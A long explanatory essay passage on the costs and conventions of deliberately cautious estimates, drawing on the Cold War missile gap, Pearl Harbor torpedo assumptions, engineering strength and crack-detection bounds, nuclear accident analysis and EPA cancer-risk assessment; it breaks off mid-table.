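The conservative estimate of an enemy's weapons is a high one, as it is for the dangerous abilities of an AI system. High estimates can also do harm, and the best-documented example is the "missile gap" of about 1957 to 1961. In August 1957, the Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which can carry a nuclear warhead between continents. That October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Many Americans came to believe that the Soviet Union was building ICBMs much faster than the United States.

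The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), which contains an internal review from 1968, concluded that US intelligence had "grossly overestimated" the Soviet force. In December 1957, the official estimate was that the Soviet Union could have 500 operational ICBMs sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961. The table gives the projections that the agencies approved in February 1960 and the actual numbers, both from a history reproduced in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*.

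| Date | Actual Soviet launchers | US Air Force estimate | Joint estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 185 | 140 to 200 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 385 | 250 to 350 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 640 | 350 to 450 |

The joint estimate for mid-1961 was 35 to 50 times too high. In September 1961, the agencies cut their figure for launchers then in service to between 10 and 25, which was still somewhat high. According to the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961), the Air Force's intelligence chief dissented. He still believed that there had been about 50 launchers in mid-1961 and that there would be about 250 by mid-1963.

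The analysts had good information about Soviet test flights but very little about production or deployment. In a briefing note from February 1961, Sherman Kent, who chaired the board that drafted the estimates, wrote that they would have preferred to give no numbers. They gave numbers anyway because the ICBM was the one threat that the United States could not answer. The consequences of error therefore influenced the decision to publish a number, though Kent didn't say that they influenced its size.

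The CIA's review also mentions the impression Sputnik had made, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev's boasts, and the analysts' belief that ICBMs were so valuable to the Soviet Union that it would build them quickly. But Soviet leaders had apparently decided in 1958 to deploy only a few of the cumbersome first model and wait for a better one.

The analysts also reasoned that a lack of firm evidence of deployment didn't show a lack of missiles. Bird and Bird describe this as the problem of proving a negative, which only full coverage of every possible launch site could have solved. But an incomplete search still provides some evidence. In April 1960, a working group reviewed about 95 suspected launch locations and could confirm only the known test range. Roland Inlow, who led the CIA's missile branch, calculated that a large programme might need as many as 500,000 construction workers, and nobody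 had seen signs of construction on that scale. Suppose an analyst had put the probability of a large programme at 50 percent, and the searches had a 60 percent chance of detecting one if it existed. After the searches found nothing, the analyst should have lowered the probability to 29 percent. That would have been too high to ignore, but it would have supported a lower estimate.

It is unclear how much of the overestimate was deliberate. Bird and Bird note that the worst exaggerations came from the Air Force, the service most likely to gain from a large missile threat. In a 1960 estimate, the Air Force expected about 200 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1961, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, expected about 50. All three had much the same thin evidence, so the pattern is suspicious. But even the lowest figure was about 12 times too high, which suggests that self-interest wasn't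 the main cause. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* says that the Air Force benefited from its high estimates, but that its motives are hard to be sure of.

According to the same article, until January 1960 the Defense Department had told Congress how many missiles the Soviet Union could build in theory, and many people mistook this for a forecast of how many it would build. They then compared it with the number the United States planned to build, which made the gap look even larger. When Thomas Gates, the defense secretary, switched to a forecast of the probable number, senators suspected a trick. Lyndon Johnson opened a hearing by saying he wanted to know why the "yardstick" had changed. The new forecast was also much too high, so removing the deliberate caution did not make up for the missing evidence.

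There is a serious case for planning against a high estimate. As defense secretary, McNamara (1967) argued in his *Mutual Deterrence* speech that the United States had to assume a "worst plausible case" about an attacker's capabilities, because if it underestimated them and lost the ability to retaliate, it might not get a second chance. This justifies buying enough missiles to survive a bad case, but a planner can do that while still telling the president how many missiles the enemy probably has.

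Overestimating was also expensive. Bird and Bird write that the Soviet successes of 1957 led the United States to start or speed up about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once. By the time of McNamara's speech, the United States had 1,000 land-based Minuteman launchers and 656 missile launchers on submarines. Some of this build-up would surely have happened even with accurate estimates, so we can't blame all of it on the missile gap. McNamara also warned of an "action-reaction phenomenon", according to the US Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967). If the United States built a heavy missile defence, for example, the Soviet Union would have a strong motive to build enough missiles to overcome it. A country that arms against an exaggerated threat may therefore help to make it real.

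High estimates also helped the Soviets bluff. According to the Arms Control Association, Khrushchev told his son that the number of missiles mattered less than the Americans' belief in Soviet power. A high estimate was the cautious one for a US official deciding how many missiles to buy, but it could be dangerous for one deciding how firmly to resist Soviet demands over Berlin, because it made the Soviet position look stronger than it was. Bird and Bird say that the 1961 correction exposed the bluff just as the Berlin crisis was nearing its peak.

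This does not mean that intelligence agencies should simply lower their figures. In a later *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, McNamara expected the Soviet Union to have 600 to 700 launchers in fiscal year 1968, above the official 1965 estimate of 514 to 582.

### Underrating an adversary

The US Navy made the opposite error before the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941. Torpedoes dropped from aircraft sink before they level out, so they need a minimum depth of water. In a February 1941 letter, preserved as the US Navy's *Exhibit No. 17 (Hart Inquiry)* (1941), Admiral Stark advised the Pacific Fleet that planes could be assumed to need at least 75 feet, and that the shallow water at Pearl Harbor limited the need for torpedo nets. That minimum might have been sensibly cautious for American pilots planning their own attacks, but the safer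 assumption for a harbour's defenders was that torpedoes could work in shallower water.

*Pearl Harbor Attack*, a report on the disaster, records that Admiral Bloch replied in March that he didn't recommend nets, partly because the harbour was 45 feet deep. The available nets were also heavy and slow to lay, and the harbour was crowded. Admiral Kimmel, who commanded the fleet, agreed to do without nets until a lighter type was available.

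In June, the Navy partly corrected itself. A letter in the US Navy's *Exhibit No. 19 (Hart Inquiry)* (1941) warned that some American and British torpedoes now dived much less than 75 feet and that no anchored ship could be assumed safe, but said an attack was "much more likely" in water at least 60 feet deep. Meanwhile, Japan was adapting its torpedoes and tactics to shallow water. The Pearl Harbor Aviation Museum says that in the open sea the unmodified torpedoes had plunged to 150 feet before climbing back. The modified ones worked in the harbour and played a crucial role in the attack, according to PBS SoCal's *The Box Fin*.

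Underrating a crane doesn't change how much it can lift, but an enemy who learns what the defenders think is impossible has a reason to work on it. The Navy's estimate described what torpedoes could do in early 1941, but the defenders needed to know what Japan might be able to do by the time it attacked. Even a 2 percent chance of a successful torpedo attack would have justified laying nets if losing the anchored ships would have been 50 times as bad as laying nets that turned out to be unnecessary.

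The Israeli military investigated its failure to prevent the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, in which about 1,200 people died and the attackers took 251 hostages. Goldenberg (2025) reports in *Israel's army admits failures on Oct. 7* that planners had thought Hamas could at worst invade from eight points on the border. It had more than 60 attack routes. Even as a worst case, eight was not a conservative estimate, because the whole range of possibilities the planners considered was too low.

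The military had also misjudged what Hamas wanted. According to its summary, quoted in CBS News' *Israel's army underestimated Hamas' capabilities before Oct. 7 attack*, the military saw Hamas as a "limited and reactive threat" and assumed there would be a warning before any large offensive. The two errors reinforced each other, so we can't tell from this case how much harm came from underrating Hamas's capabilities alone.

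A low estimate of a feared capability can also go uncorrected, since people tend to look less closely at threats they consider small. Alarm about Soviet missiles gave the United States a reason to keep looking, and its first successful spy satellite, in August 1960, produced more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 earlier spy-plane flights. In the hours before Hamas attacked Israel, the Israeli military had evidence that Hamas fighters had switched their phones to the Israeli network. But because commanders believed Hamas didn't want a war, they didn't take action that might have stopped the fighters.

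## How engineers set deliberately low figures for strength and detection

Engineers who design buildings, aircraft and reactors usually have rules for how far to adjust an estimate, which intelligence agencies lacked when raising their estimates of Soviet missiles. Engineering codes specify which percentile of a strength or load to use, and some also specify how to allow for too little test data.

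### Concrete and the loads on it

Two samples from the same batch of concrete rarely break at the same stress, so a designer has to choose one strength for the calculations. The Eurocodes, the European standards for structural design, start from the characteristic strength. This is the 5th percentile, so 95 percent of the concrete should be stronger. Suppose the strength follows a bell curve with a mean of 38 megapascals (MPa, a unit of stress) and a standard deviation of 5 MPa. The 5th percentile of a bell curve lies 1.645 standard deviations below the mean, so the characteristic strength is

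38 − 1.645 × 5 = 29.8 MPa.

The designer then divides this figure by a partial safety factor, normally 1.5 for concrete, and gets a design strength of 19.9 MPa, just over half the average. On this bell curve, only about 1 sample in 7,000 would be weaker than that, but this isn't the chance that a column fails. The factor also has to cover problems that don't show up in the samples, such as badly compacted concrete on site, columns slightly thinner than the drawings, and errors in the formulas that turn strength into load capacity.

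High loads are the dangerous ones, so engineers estimate loads cautiously by choosing high figures. For wind and snow, the Eurocodes use a value with only a 2 percent chance of being exceeded in any year. Designers normally multiply such variable loads by another 1.5, and the weight of the structure itself, which is easier to predict, by 1.35.

A concrete column with a cross-section of 100,000 square millimetres can carry about 1,990 kilonewtons (kN) at the design strength, not counting its steel reinforcement. If it has to support 800 kN of permanent weight and 600 kN of variable load, the design load is 800 × 1.35 + 600 × 1.5, or 1,980 kN, so the column just passes. With concrete of average strength, it would carry 3,800 kN, about 2.7 times the 1,400 kN load before the factors are applied.

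The characteristic strength changes with the evidence about the concrete, usually without any change in the factor. If a supplier mixes its concrete more consistently and the standard deviation falls to 3 MPa, the characteristic strength rises to 33.1 MPa, while the factor stays at 1.5. The committees behind the Eurocodes relied mainly on long experience of which buildings stay up, and did not calculate the percentile or the factor from the consequences of error. A 5th percentile would be the best single figure if overrating the concrete were 19 times as bad as underrating it.

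### Metals in aircraft

The concrete calculation treats the mean and standard deviation as known. A handful of tests can't settle either of them, so aircraft engineers use a confidence bound. This is a limit calculated from test data by a method that puts it on the intended side of the truth in a stated share of cases. Two such bounds are standard:

- An A-basis value is a strength that at least 99 percent of the material should reach or exceed, with 95 percent confidence.
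- A B-basis value is a strength that at least 90 percent of the material should reach or exceed, with 95 percent confidence.

The 95 percent refers to how often the method gives a low enough value. If many laboratories tested samples of the same alloy and each calculated a B-basis value, about 95 percent of the values would lie below the alloy's true 10th percentile and the rest would lie above it.

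If the data follow a bell curve, the bound is the sample mean minus k sample standard deviations, where k shrinks as the number of tests grows. The table shows the results for an alloy whose test pieces have a mean strength of 500 MPa and a standard deviation of 15 MPa.

| Test pieces | B-basis value (MPa) | A-basis value (MPa) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 465 | 440 |
| 30 | 473 | 454 |
| 100 | 477 | 460 |
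| Unlimited | 481 | 465 |

With unlimited data, the B-basis and A-basis values are the 10th and 1st percentiles of strength. With only ten test pieces, the engineer must lower the B-basis value by another 16 MPa and the A-basis value by another 25 MPa because she knows so little about the alloy. Testing more pieces would let her restore most of that reduction, even though the metal is the same.

US airworthiness rules require the A-basis level of assurance where the failure of a single part would destroy the integrity of the structure, and allow the B-basis level where other parts would take over the load. Engineers therefore choose the percentile according to the consequences of failure and use tests to find its value.

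### The crack that an inspector might miss

A strong alloy can still fail if it contains a crack. Inspectors look for cracks with X-rays, ultrasound, fluorescent dye that seeps into openings (penetrant inspection) or electric currents induced in the metal (eddy-current inspection). Engineers rely on inspectors' ability to find cracks. Inspectors find nearly all large cracks but few tiny ones.

The US Department of Defense handbook *Nondestructive Evaluation System Reliability Assessment* (2009) defines two crack sizes that engineers use to summarise this ability. The a90 is the best estimate of the size at which inspectors find 90 percent of cracks, and it is too small about half the time. The a90/95 is an upper 95 percent confidence bound on a90, which would exceed the true value in 95 percent of similar experiments. A pessimistic estimate of inspectors' ability is therefore a larger crack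 size. If tests give an a90 of 1.0 mm and an a90/95 of 1.3 mm, the engineer assumes that inspectors have missed a 1.3 mm crack and calculates how long the part would last with it.

According to the handbook, such tests aim to find the largest crack that an inspection can miss, not the smallest it can find. This is the right aim, but a90/95 doesn't quite achieve it. At a true detection rate of 90 percent, inspectors still miss one crack in ten, and they can miss a larger one if their attention lapses.

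The two percentages in the 90/95 target are conventions. *A unifying review of NDE models towards optimal decision support* (2021) cites a 1979 source that called their basis arbitrary and linked them to the degree of conservatism required and the practicalities of testing. According to the review, the target is still considered best practice.

The result also depends on the inspector. In *Model-Assisted Probability of Detection Studies for Image-Based Human Inspection* (Xia, Meeker and colleagues, 2026), five inspectors each went twice through simulated X-ray images of welds containing 105 artificial cracks. Differences between the cracks mattered most, but the inspectors also differed appreciably. The Department of Defense handbook rejects tests that use only the inspector known to be the most capable, since other people will do most of the real inspections.

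### The test with 29 cracks

Estimating a90/95 takes 40 to 60 cracks of different sizes. NASA also accepts a simpler test, which Koshti, Parker and colleagues (2021) describe in *Guidebook for Limited Sample Probability of Detection (LS-POD) Demonstration*. An inspector examines 29 specimens with cracks of one target size, mixed with uncracked places, and passes by finding all 29 cracks.

If an inspector finds each crack with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of finding all n cracks is pⁿ. At a true detection rate of 90 percent, this chance is 0.9²⁸ = 0.052 for 28 cracks and 0.9²⁹ = 0.047 for 29. So 29 is the smallest number of cracks for which an inspector at or below 90 percent has less than a 5 percent chance of finding them all. Finding all 29 therefore demonstrates a detection rate above 90 percent with 95 percent confidence.

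Good inspectors often fail the test. Someone who finds 98 percent of cracks has a 44 percent chance of failing (1 − 0.98²⁹). The result also understates the ability of many who pass, because an inspector with a perfect score gets credit only for "at least 90 percent".

NASA lets an inspector who misses a crack continue to 46 cracks and pass by finding 45, according to *A Survey of NASA Standard Nondestructive Evaluation (NDE)* (Parker, Koshti and colleagues, 2022). The table gives the chance of passing for inspectors of different ability, assuming the first 29 cracks count toward the 46.

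| True detection rate | Passes with 29 of 29 | Passes with 29 of 29, or then 45 of 46 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 7% |
| 95% | 23% | 37% |
| 98% | 56% | 79% |
| 99% | 75% | 93% |

The second chance more than halves the failures among inspectors with a 98 percent detection rate, but it slightly weakens the guarantee. An inspector with a 90 percent detection rate has less than a 5 percent chance of passing under either rule alone, but a 7 percent chance if allowed to try the second after failing the first. This lowers the confidence from over 95 percent to about 93 percent.

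Koshti and colleagues point out that an inspector who calls every spot a crack has a perfect detection rate, which is why a detection test needs uncracked places too. False alarms lead to extra analysis, needless repairs and scrapped parts. NASA requires testers to measure the false-alarm rate but sets no maximum. If inspectors become stricter about what counts as a crack, they raise fewer false alarms, but the smallest crack they can reliably find may get bigger.

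Making 29 cracks of the right size is also difficult for many NASA parts. The guidebook's alternative uses fewer cracks by recording the strength of the instrument's signal for each one, which gives more information than recording only a hit or miss.

### NASA's conservative crack sizes

For common inspection methods, NASA publishes standard crack sizes instead of putting every inspector through such a test. Most trained and certified inspectors should be able to find cracks of these sizes with 90/95 reliability, and NASA treats the sizes as conservative. Engineers use them in most fracture calculations for human spaceflight. In the original Space Shuttle plan, a part whose failure would destroy the vehicle had to last more than four lifetimes with a crack of the standard size. If it couldn't, it needed a more sensitive inspection.

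Parker and colleagues tried to find out where the sizes came from. The trail led to a 1973 study by C. R. Bishop of Rockwell, the shuttle's builder, in which inspectors from three facilities looked for 420 cracks in 164 aluminium specimens. Five inspectors used ultrasound, five used eddy currents, seven used X-rays and seven used penetrant. Bishop wanted the crack size at which 95 percent of inspectors would achieve 90/95 detection. This was an advanced idea for its time, but the review found several faults in the execution:

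- Bishop grouped cracks of very different sizes as if they were equally easy to find. One group ranged from 0.43 to 4.5 mm deep.
- For 9 of the 24 inspectors, including 6 of the 7 using X-rays, the data didn't reach the required standard, and Bishop extrapolated.
- Chemicals had etched the surface of every specimen before inspection, which left many of the cracks visible to the naked eye. NASA requires etching before penetrant inspection but not before X-rays.
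- None of the specimens was free of cracks, so the study couldn't measure false alarms.

The grouping helps explain why the results were too optimistic. Suppose an inspector misses 5 of the 13 smallest cracks and finds all of the next 90. The inspector has found 98 of 103 cracks, so the group as a whole meets the 90/95 standard. Bishop's method would then credit the inspector with meeting that standard for cracks as small as the smallest in the group, even though the inspector found only 62 percent of the 13 smallest.

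Parker and colleagues reanalysed the data by fitting a detection curve for each inspector and then calculating the crack size that would cover 95 percent of inspectors. The table compares their results with Bishop's and with the sizes in NASA's standard. The last column gives the reanalysis's estimate of the share of inspectors who would achieve 90/95 detection at the standard size. "Compact" cracks are twice as long as they are deep, and "long" ones are ten times as long.

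| Method and crack shape | Bishop, 1973 | Reanalysis, 2022 | NASA's standard | Inspectors covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray (depth as share of thickness) | 70% | 83% | 70% | 50% |
| Penetrant, compact (area) | 6.2 mm² | 5.6 mm² | 5.7 mm² | 95% |
| Penetrant, long (area) | 6.2 mm² | 5.6 mm² | 3.2 mm² | 51% |
| Ultrasound, compact (area) | 4.6 mm² | 11.9 mm² | 4.3 mm² | 42% |
| Ultrasound, long (area) | 4.6 mm² | 11.9 mm² | 4.6 mm² | 45% |
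| Eddy current, compact (depth) | 0.97 mm | 1.45 mm | 1.27 mm | 85% |
| Eddy current, long (depth) | 0.97 mm | 1.45 mm | 0.51 mm | 17% |

Only one of the seven sizes covers 95 percent of inspectors, and only because Bishop misplaced a decimal when taking a square root in the penetrant calculation. The mistake raised the figure from 2.6 mm², less than half of what the reanalysis supports, to 6.2 mm². The plan for the shuttle used a value close to the higher figure.

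The reviewers could find no detection study behind most of the other sizes in the standard, including those for cracks at edges and holes. Interviews suggested that these sizes came from engineering judgement and computer simulation. A 1985 NASA document also listed smaller sizes for more sensitive penetrant inspections. Most of these were exactly half the standard length, and the reviewers suspected that someone had simply halved the standard figures.

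The reanalysis has weaknesses too. Parker and colleagues left out one penetrant inspector and one eddy-current inspector because their results were far worse than the others'. The penetrant inspector needed a crack about nine times as large as the next worst inspector. This may have been a recording error, but if the aim is to cover 95 percent of inspectors, dropping the worst of seven is a major omission. Keeping both inspectors would have raised the new figures and made the old ones look worse. On the other hand, only four eddy-current inspectors remained, and using so few raises the bound. Ultrasonic inspection also takes so many forms that the reviewers advise against giving one figure for all of them.

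The data are also 50 years old. Some methods have improved since then, though penetrant inspection has probably changed little. The reviewers found no comparable modern study, so although they showed that the evidence never supported most of these sizes as 95 percent figures, they did not establish how many cracks today's inspectors miss. NASA's written rule requires only 90/95 detection and doesn't specify a share of inspectors, so the agency had not broken it. Most of the sizes are roughly what a typical inspector can detect, but engineers had assumed that nearly all inspectors could detect them.

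NASA knows of no failure in nearly 50 years that it could attribute to the standard sizes. This record is stronger evidence that the spacecraft are safe than that the sizes are correct. A wrong size causes an accident only if a part contains a crack that large, the inspector misses it, and it then grows fast enough to use up the other margins. Suppose 1 part in 1,000 has such a crack and inspectors miss 30 percent of them instead of 10 percent. Among 1,000 parts, the chance that inspectors miss no cracks falls only from 90 to 74 percent.

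*NASA NDE Fracture Critical Detectable Flaw Sizes History and Methodology* (Parker, Koshti and colleagues, 2023) sets out a rule for the next edition of the standard. A study must include at least 10 inspectors representative of those who will do the work, and it must report each inspector's a90/95 and false-alarm rate. The new sizes must cover 90 percent of inspectors, an explicit target, though lower than Bishop's 95 percent.

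### Calculated temperatures in a reactor accident

In nuclear accident analysis, engineers make a cautious estimate of the load. If a large pipe breaks and a reactor loses its cooling water, emergency systems must keep the metal tubes around the fuel from getting too hot. US rules set the limit at 2,200°F, about 1,200°C. Engineers can't test this by breaking the pipe, so they calculate the peak temperature, erring on the high side to be cautious.

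Rules from 1974, known as Appendix K, ensured this by prescribing the assumptions. One was that the reactor had been running at 102 percent of its licensed power when the pipe broke. Later research showed that the calculated temperatures were far higher than such an accident would really produce. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) changed the rules in 1988, and the NRC's *Best-Estimate Calculations of Emergency Core Cooling System Performance* (1989) gives the reasons. The prescribed methods had restricted how some plants could operate, with no benefit to safety. They had also drawn staff at the NRC and in industry away from real safety questions and into analyses "with assumptions known to be nonphysical".

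Operators can now choose best estimate plus uncertainty. They calculate the accident as realistically as they can, work out the uncertainty in the result, and show that the temperature will very probably stay below the limit. The NRC guide puts the caution into the last step. A model should predict the mean of the experimental data, not an upper bound. If the model leaves out a physical effect, the analyst should normally widen the uncertainty instead of adding a bias. The guide allows exceptions, such as when researchers know only an upper bound for a quantity.

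A reactor calculation can have dozens of uncertain inputs. Analysts can use a formula by the statistician Samuel Wilks to find an upper bound on the result without knowing the shape of its distribution. They run the calculation 59 times, drawing all the inputs at random from their distributions each time, and take the highest temperature. Each run has a 95 percent chance of falling below the true 95th percentile, so the chance that all 59 do is 0.95⁵⁹, or 0.048. The highest result is therefore above the 95th percentile with just over 95 percent confidence. The arithmetic is the same as in the test with 29 cracks. It also applies to materials with any shape of strength distribution, where the weakest of 29 test pieces can serve as a B-basis value and the weakest of 299 as an A-basis value.

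A bound from only 59 runs is usually higher than it needs to be, and it varies a lot. Suppose peak temperatures follow a bell curve with a mean of 900°C and a standard deviation of 60°C, which puts the 95th percentile at 999°C. The highest of 59 runs would fall between 999 and 1,088°C in 90 percent of analyses. An analyst who instead uses the third-highest of 124 runs gets the same 95 percent confidence, with a bound that tends to be closer to the 95th percentile.

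*Basis of Best-Estimate Plus Uncertainties (BEPU) Methodologies in Deterministic Safety Analysis* (Rafael Mendizábal Sanz, 2024), a book from Spain's nuclear regulator, notes that a regulator may see an advantage in less efficient methods because their higher bounds add safety margin. But the size of that extra margin depends on how few runs the analyst did and on chance, not on how dangerous the reactor is. A regulator who wants more caution can ask for the 99th percentile instead.

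The change has been gradual. In 2000, the NRC noted that most evaluations of emergency cooling still used Appendix K, and it relaxed the 102 percent assumption for operators who could show that they measured reactor power more accurately. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Best Estimate Safety Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* (2008) supports the realistic method as one option for demonstrating adequate margins. *Integrated Safety Margin Quantification* (Yu, Zhang and Labeau, 2026) reports that the method is now widely used, especially for loss-of-coolant accidents. Analysts typically calculate a 95/95 bound for the physics but still make pessimistic assumptions about which safety systems will work.

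Yu and colleagues propose treating those systems realistically as well. They modelled a break 3 to 8 inches wide in a pipe of a 1,000-megawatt reactor and considered three states of the emergency pumps, with probabilities taken from the plant's risk model. In the worst state, which had a probability of 0.12 percent, the chance of exceeding the temperature limit was about one in six. With all three states weighted by their probabilities, the chance of staying below the limit was 0.9998. An analysis that assumed only the worst state would have shown a serious problem but not how unlikely it was.

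Even this study includes some deliberate caution. Its computer model divides the reactor core too coarsely to show local hot spots, so Yu and colleagues lowered the temperature limit from the legal 1,200°C to 600°C. The 0.9998 is therefore the chance of staying below 600°C. The researchers explain why they lowered the limit, but they don't calculate how much of the 600°C reduction the hot spots account for.

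The NRC has also proposed a broad revision of its rules in response to an executive order of May 2025, which called for safety assessments to focus on "credible, realistic risks". Under the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, operators could make some changes to their calculation methods without NRC review if they had an acceptable programme for checking their models and quantifying the uncertainty. Those changes would then rely heavily on the operator's own uncertainty figures. The NASA review shows that mistakes in such figures can go unnoticed for decades, so having fewer outside checks would be a real drawback.

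### Are these figures biased beliefs?

A designer who uses 19.9 MPa in a calculation expects the concrete to be stronger than that. To predict how far a floor will actually sag, she uses the concrete's mean stiffness. In earthquake design she may need a high figure for strength. Engineers want beams to fail before columns, since a building can survive damaged beams but may collapse if its columns fail. A beam that is stronger than expected could pass too much force to the columns, so designers assume a higher beam strength when they check the columns. They can do this only because they know the likely range of strengths, not just the low figure.

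A-basis values, a90/95 and the 59-run bound are labelled bounds, since each has a stated percentage and confidence. The design strength of concrete is less informative because its factor of 1.5 covers several kinds of error at once and has no stated confidence, though readers can tell from its name that it isn't an estimate. Appendix K came closest to a biased estimate, because its output was a "calculated temperature" that included an unknown amount of caution. Even in that case, the engineers knew that the assumptions were unrealistic.

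A label can also be wrong, as it was for most of NASA's standard crack sizes. But reviewers could test the claim half a century later because Bishop had stated a target of 95 percent of inspectors and published every hit and miss. If the 1973 report had only called its crack sizes conservative, reviewers would have had no definite claim to test.

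## What goes wrong when cautious estimates are combined or compared

A cautious figure for one alloy or one crack works well if everyone knows how cautious it is. Health regulators have a harder job because they must multiply several uncertain figures together to estimate how many cancers a chemical will cause, and then decide which chemicals to control first. A chemical's power to cause cancer is a feared capability, so the cautious estimate is high. A little caution in each figure can produce an enormous overestimate, and if the estimates for some chemicals are more cautious than for others, regulators may control the wrong ones.

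### Multiplying cautious figures

Nichols and Zeckhauser, in *The Perils of Prudence* (1986), described how the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated cancer risks at the time. Its staff worked out how much of a chemical factories released, how much of it people took in, and how likely that dose was to cause cancer. At most steps they chose an assumption that gave a high answer:

- They often assumed that factories ran at full capacity, though few did.
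- They calculated the "maximum individual risk" for someone who spends a whole lifetime outdoors at the most polluted spot.
- They converted doses from mice to people by surface area instead of weight, which raised the estimated risk about 13-fold. Studies of chemicals tested in several species gave little reason to prefer either method.
- They counted benign tumours in test animals as well as malignant ones.

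If a risk estimate is the product of five independent factors and the assessor doubles the expected value of each, the result is 2⁵, or 32, times the expected risk. In a real case, analysts tried two values for each of three assumptions about perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning fluid, and their highest risk estimate was 35,000 times their lowest. They couldn't tell from the science which combination was best, but under its usual procedure EPA would have picked the more cautious value for all three.

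Percentiles also compound, though more slowly than some critics have claimed. If each of three figures has a 5 percent chance of being too low, the chance that their product is too low is greater than the 1 in 8,000 obtained by calculating 0.05³. As Finkel explained in *Is Risk Assessment Really Too Conservative?* (1989), the product can be too low even when only one of the figures is, as long as that figure is too low by a large enough margin.

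Suppose the three factors are independent and lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow bell curves, and that each logarithm has a standard deviation of σ. Multiplying the factors adds their logarithms, so the product of their 95th percentiles has a logarithm 3 × 1.645σ above the median. The standard deviation of the summed logarithms is only √3 × σ, which puts the product 1.645 × √3, or 2.85, standard deviations above the median. This is about the 99.8th percentile, which leaves a 1 in 460 chance that the true value is higher.

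The table shows how quickly the two calculations diverge when each factor has a median of 1 and a 95th percentile of 3.

| Number of factors | 95th percentiles multiplied together | True 95th percentile of the product | Chance that the multiplied figure is too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 in 20 |
| 2 | 9 | 4.7 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 27 | 6.7 | 1 in 460 |
| 5 | 243 | 11.7 | 1 in 8,500 |

An assessor who wants 95 percent confidence in the final figure should work out the distribution of the product and take its 95th percentile. With five factors, this gives 11.7, while multiplying the upper bounds gives 243. Even a single assessor who multiplies upper bounds can count the same caution twice, as the analyst and the manager did between them.

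### Controlling the wrong chemical

If every estimate were 32 times too high, regulators could still tell which risks were largest. Nichols and Zeckhauser's main complaint was that the exaggeration varied. In their example, substance A is twice as dangerous as substance B, but assessors overestimate A's risk by a factor of 2 and B's by a factor of 10. If A causes 20 cancers a year and B causes 10, the official estimates will be 40 and 100, so B will look two and a half times as dangerous as A.

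A regulator who can afford to control only one of them will choose B and prevent 10 cancers instead of 20. If there is money to control both, the exaggeration might waste some of it but won't cause any deaths. The National Academy of Engineering's *Resource Constraints and Risk Management* (1986) makes the same distinction. Caution protects people when a regulator looks at one risk alone, but it can increase the total harm when money or attention is limited.

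Even a uniform rule can exaggerate some risks more than others. EPA's assessors used the results from the most sensitive group of animals, so a chemical could look more dangerous because it had been tested more often. Suppose two chemicals are equally potent, but one has been tested four times and the other once. If the logarithm of each test result has a standard deviation equivalent to a factor of three, the highest of the four results will typically be about three times the true potency, while the single result is as likely to be too low as too high. The chemical with four tests will therefore tend to look about three times as potent as the other.

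Nichols and Zeckhauser found a case of uneven caution in the EPA's 1985 decision to cut the lead in petrol. The agency estimated that the cut would reduce the number of children with potentially hazardous blood lead levels by 150,000 and might prevent 5,000 deaths a year from cardiovascular disease. Critics objected that refiners would replace the lead with more benzene, which causes cancer.

EPA had used very different methods to estimate the risks from benzene and lead. For benzene, it started from workers who had breathed several hundred parts per million and extrapolated in a straight line to a few parts per billion. For lead, it counted only effects that researchers had observed at or near current levels, and its estimate of deaths covered only white men aged 40 to 59. The comparison was therefore biased against removing the lead.

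EPA treated the risks from lead and benzene very unequally, and could have misranked them as a result. This didn't change its decision, because even the cautious estimate for benzene was fewer than four cancers a year from service stations. Further analysis suggested that removing lead would reduce benzene emissions overall, since leaded petrol ruined the catalytic converters that clean exhaust.

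### Risk aversion without exaggeration

Nichols and Zeckhauser proposed that regulators use the mean risk instead of an upper bound. Suppose scientists think there is a 90 percent chance that a chemical's cancer risk is 1 in 100,000 and a 10 percent chance that it is 1 in 10,000. The mean is 1.9 in 100,000, which is about a fifth of the upper bound but almost twice the most likely value. A regulator who used most likely values would therefore underestimate such risks on average.

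They tested the idea on a choice between two pesticides. Pesticide A gives each person exposed to it a 1 in 10,000 chance of cancer per year. Pesticide B is probably harmless, but there is a 5 percent chance that it carries a risk of 1 in 1,000. Judged by its worst case, B is ten times as dangerous. But its expected risk is only 5 percent of 1 in 1,000, or 1 in 20,000. Among a million people, A would cause about 100 cancers a year and B an average of 50, so the "safe" choice doubles the expected number of cancers. (The article's own counts are a tenth of what its stated risks imply, but the ratio is the same.)

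People who defend high estimates sometimes say that the public is averse to risk. Nichols and Zeckhauser answered that risk aversion is a preference between outcomes and gives nobody a reason to misstate the odds. Someone might pay $200 to insure a $100,000 house against a 1 in 1,000 chance of fire, although the expected loss is only $100, without believing that the chance is 1 in 500. Risk aversion also makes no difference for one person choosing between the pesticides, because the possible outcomes with both are the same, cancer or no cancer, and B makes cancer less likely.

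A government could reasonably see the choice differently if it regards 1,000 cancers as more than ten times as bad as 100. Suppose the harm grows with the square of the number of cases. The expected harm is then 100², or 10,000, for A and 0.05 × 1,000², or 50,000, for B, so the government should choose A. Nichols and Zeckhauser doubted that deaths should count this way, especially when the extra cancers would be scattered among hundreds of thousands of others. But a government that disagrees with them can still use accurate probabilities. Similarly, people who think cancer is a worse way to die than a heart attack can give each cancer death more weight without raising the estimated number of deaths.

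### When caution makes a risk look smaller

The reliability of safety equipment is a capability people rely on, so the cautious estimate is a low one. Underestimating it makes a plant look more dangerous overall, but can make some of the plant's risks look relatively unimportant. *Understanding Relative Risk* (El-Shanawany, 2014) gives the example of a system with two protective barriers, either of which can prevent an accident. The best estimate is that each barrier fails 1 time in 1,000 when needed, but a cautious analyst assumes 1 in 100. Operators occasionally take one barrier out of service for maintenance and rely on the other.

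| | Cautious figures | Best estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that one barrier fails | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
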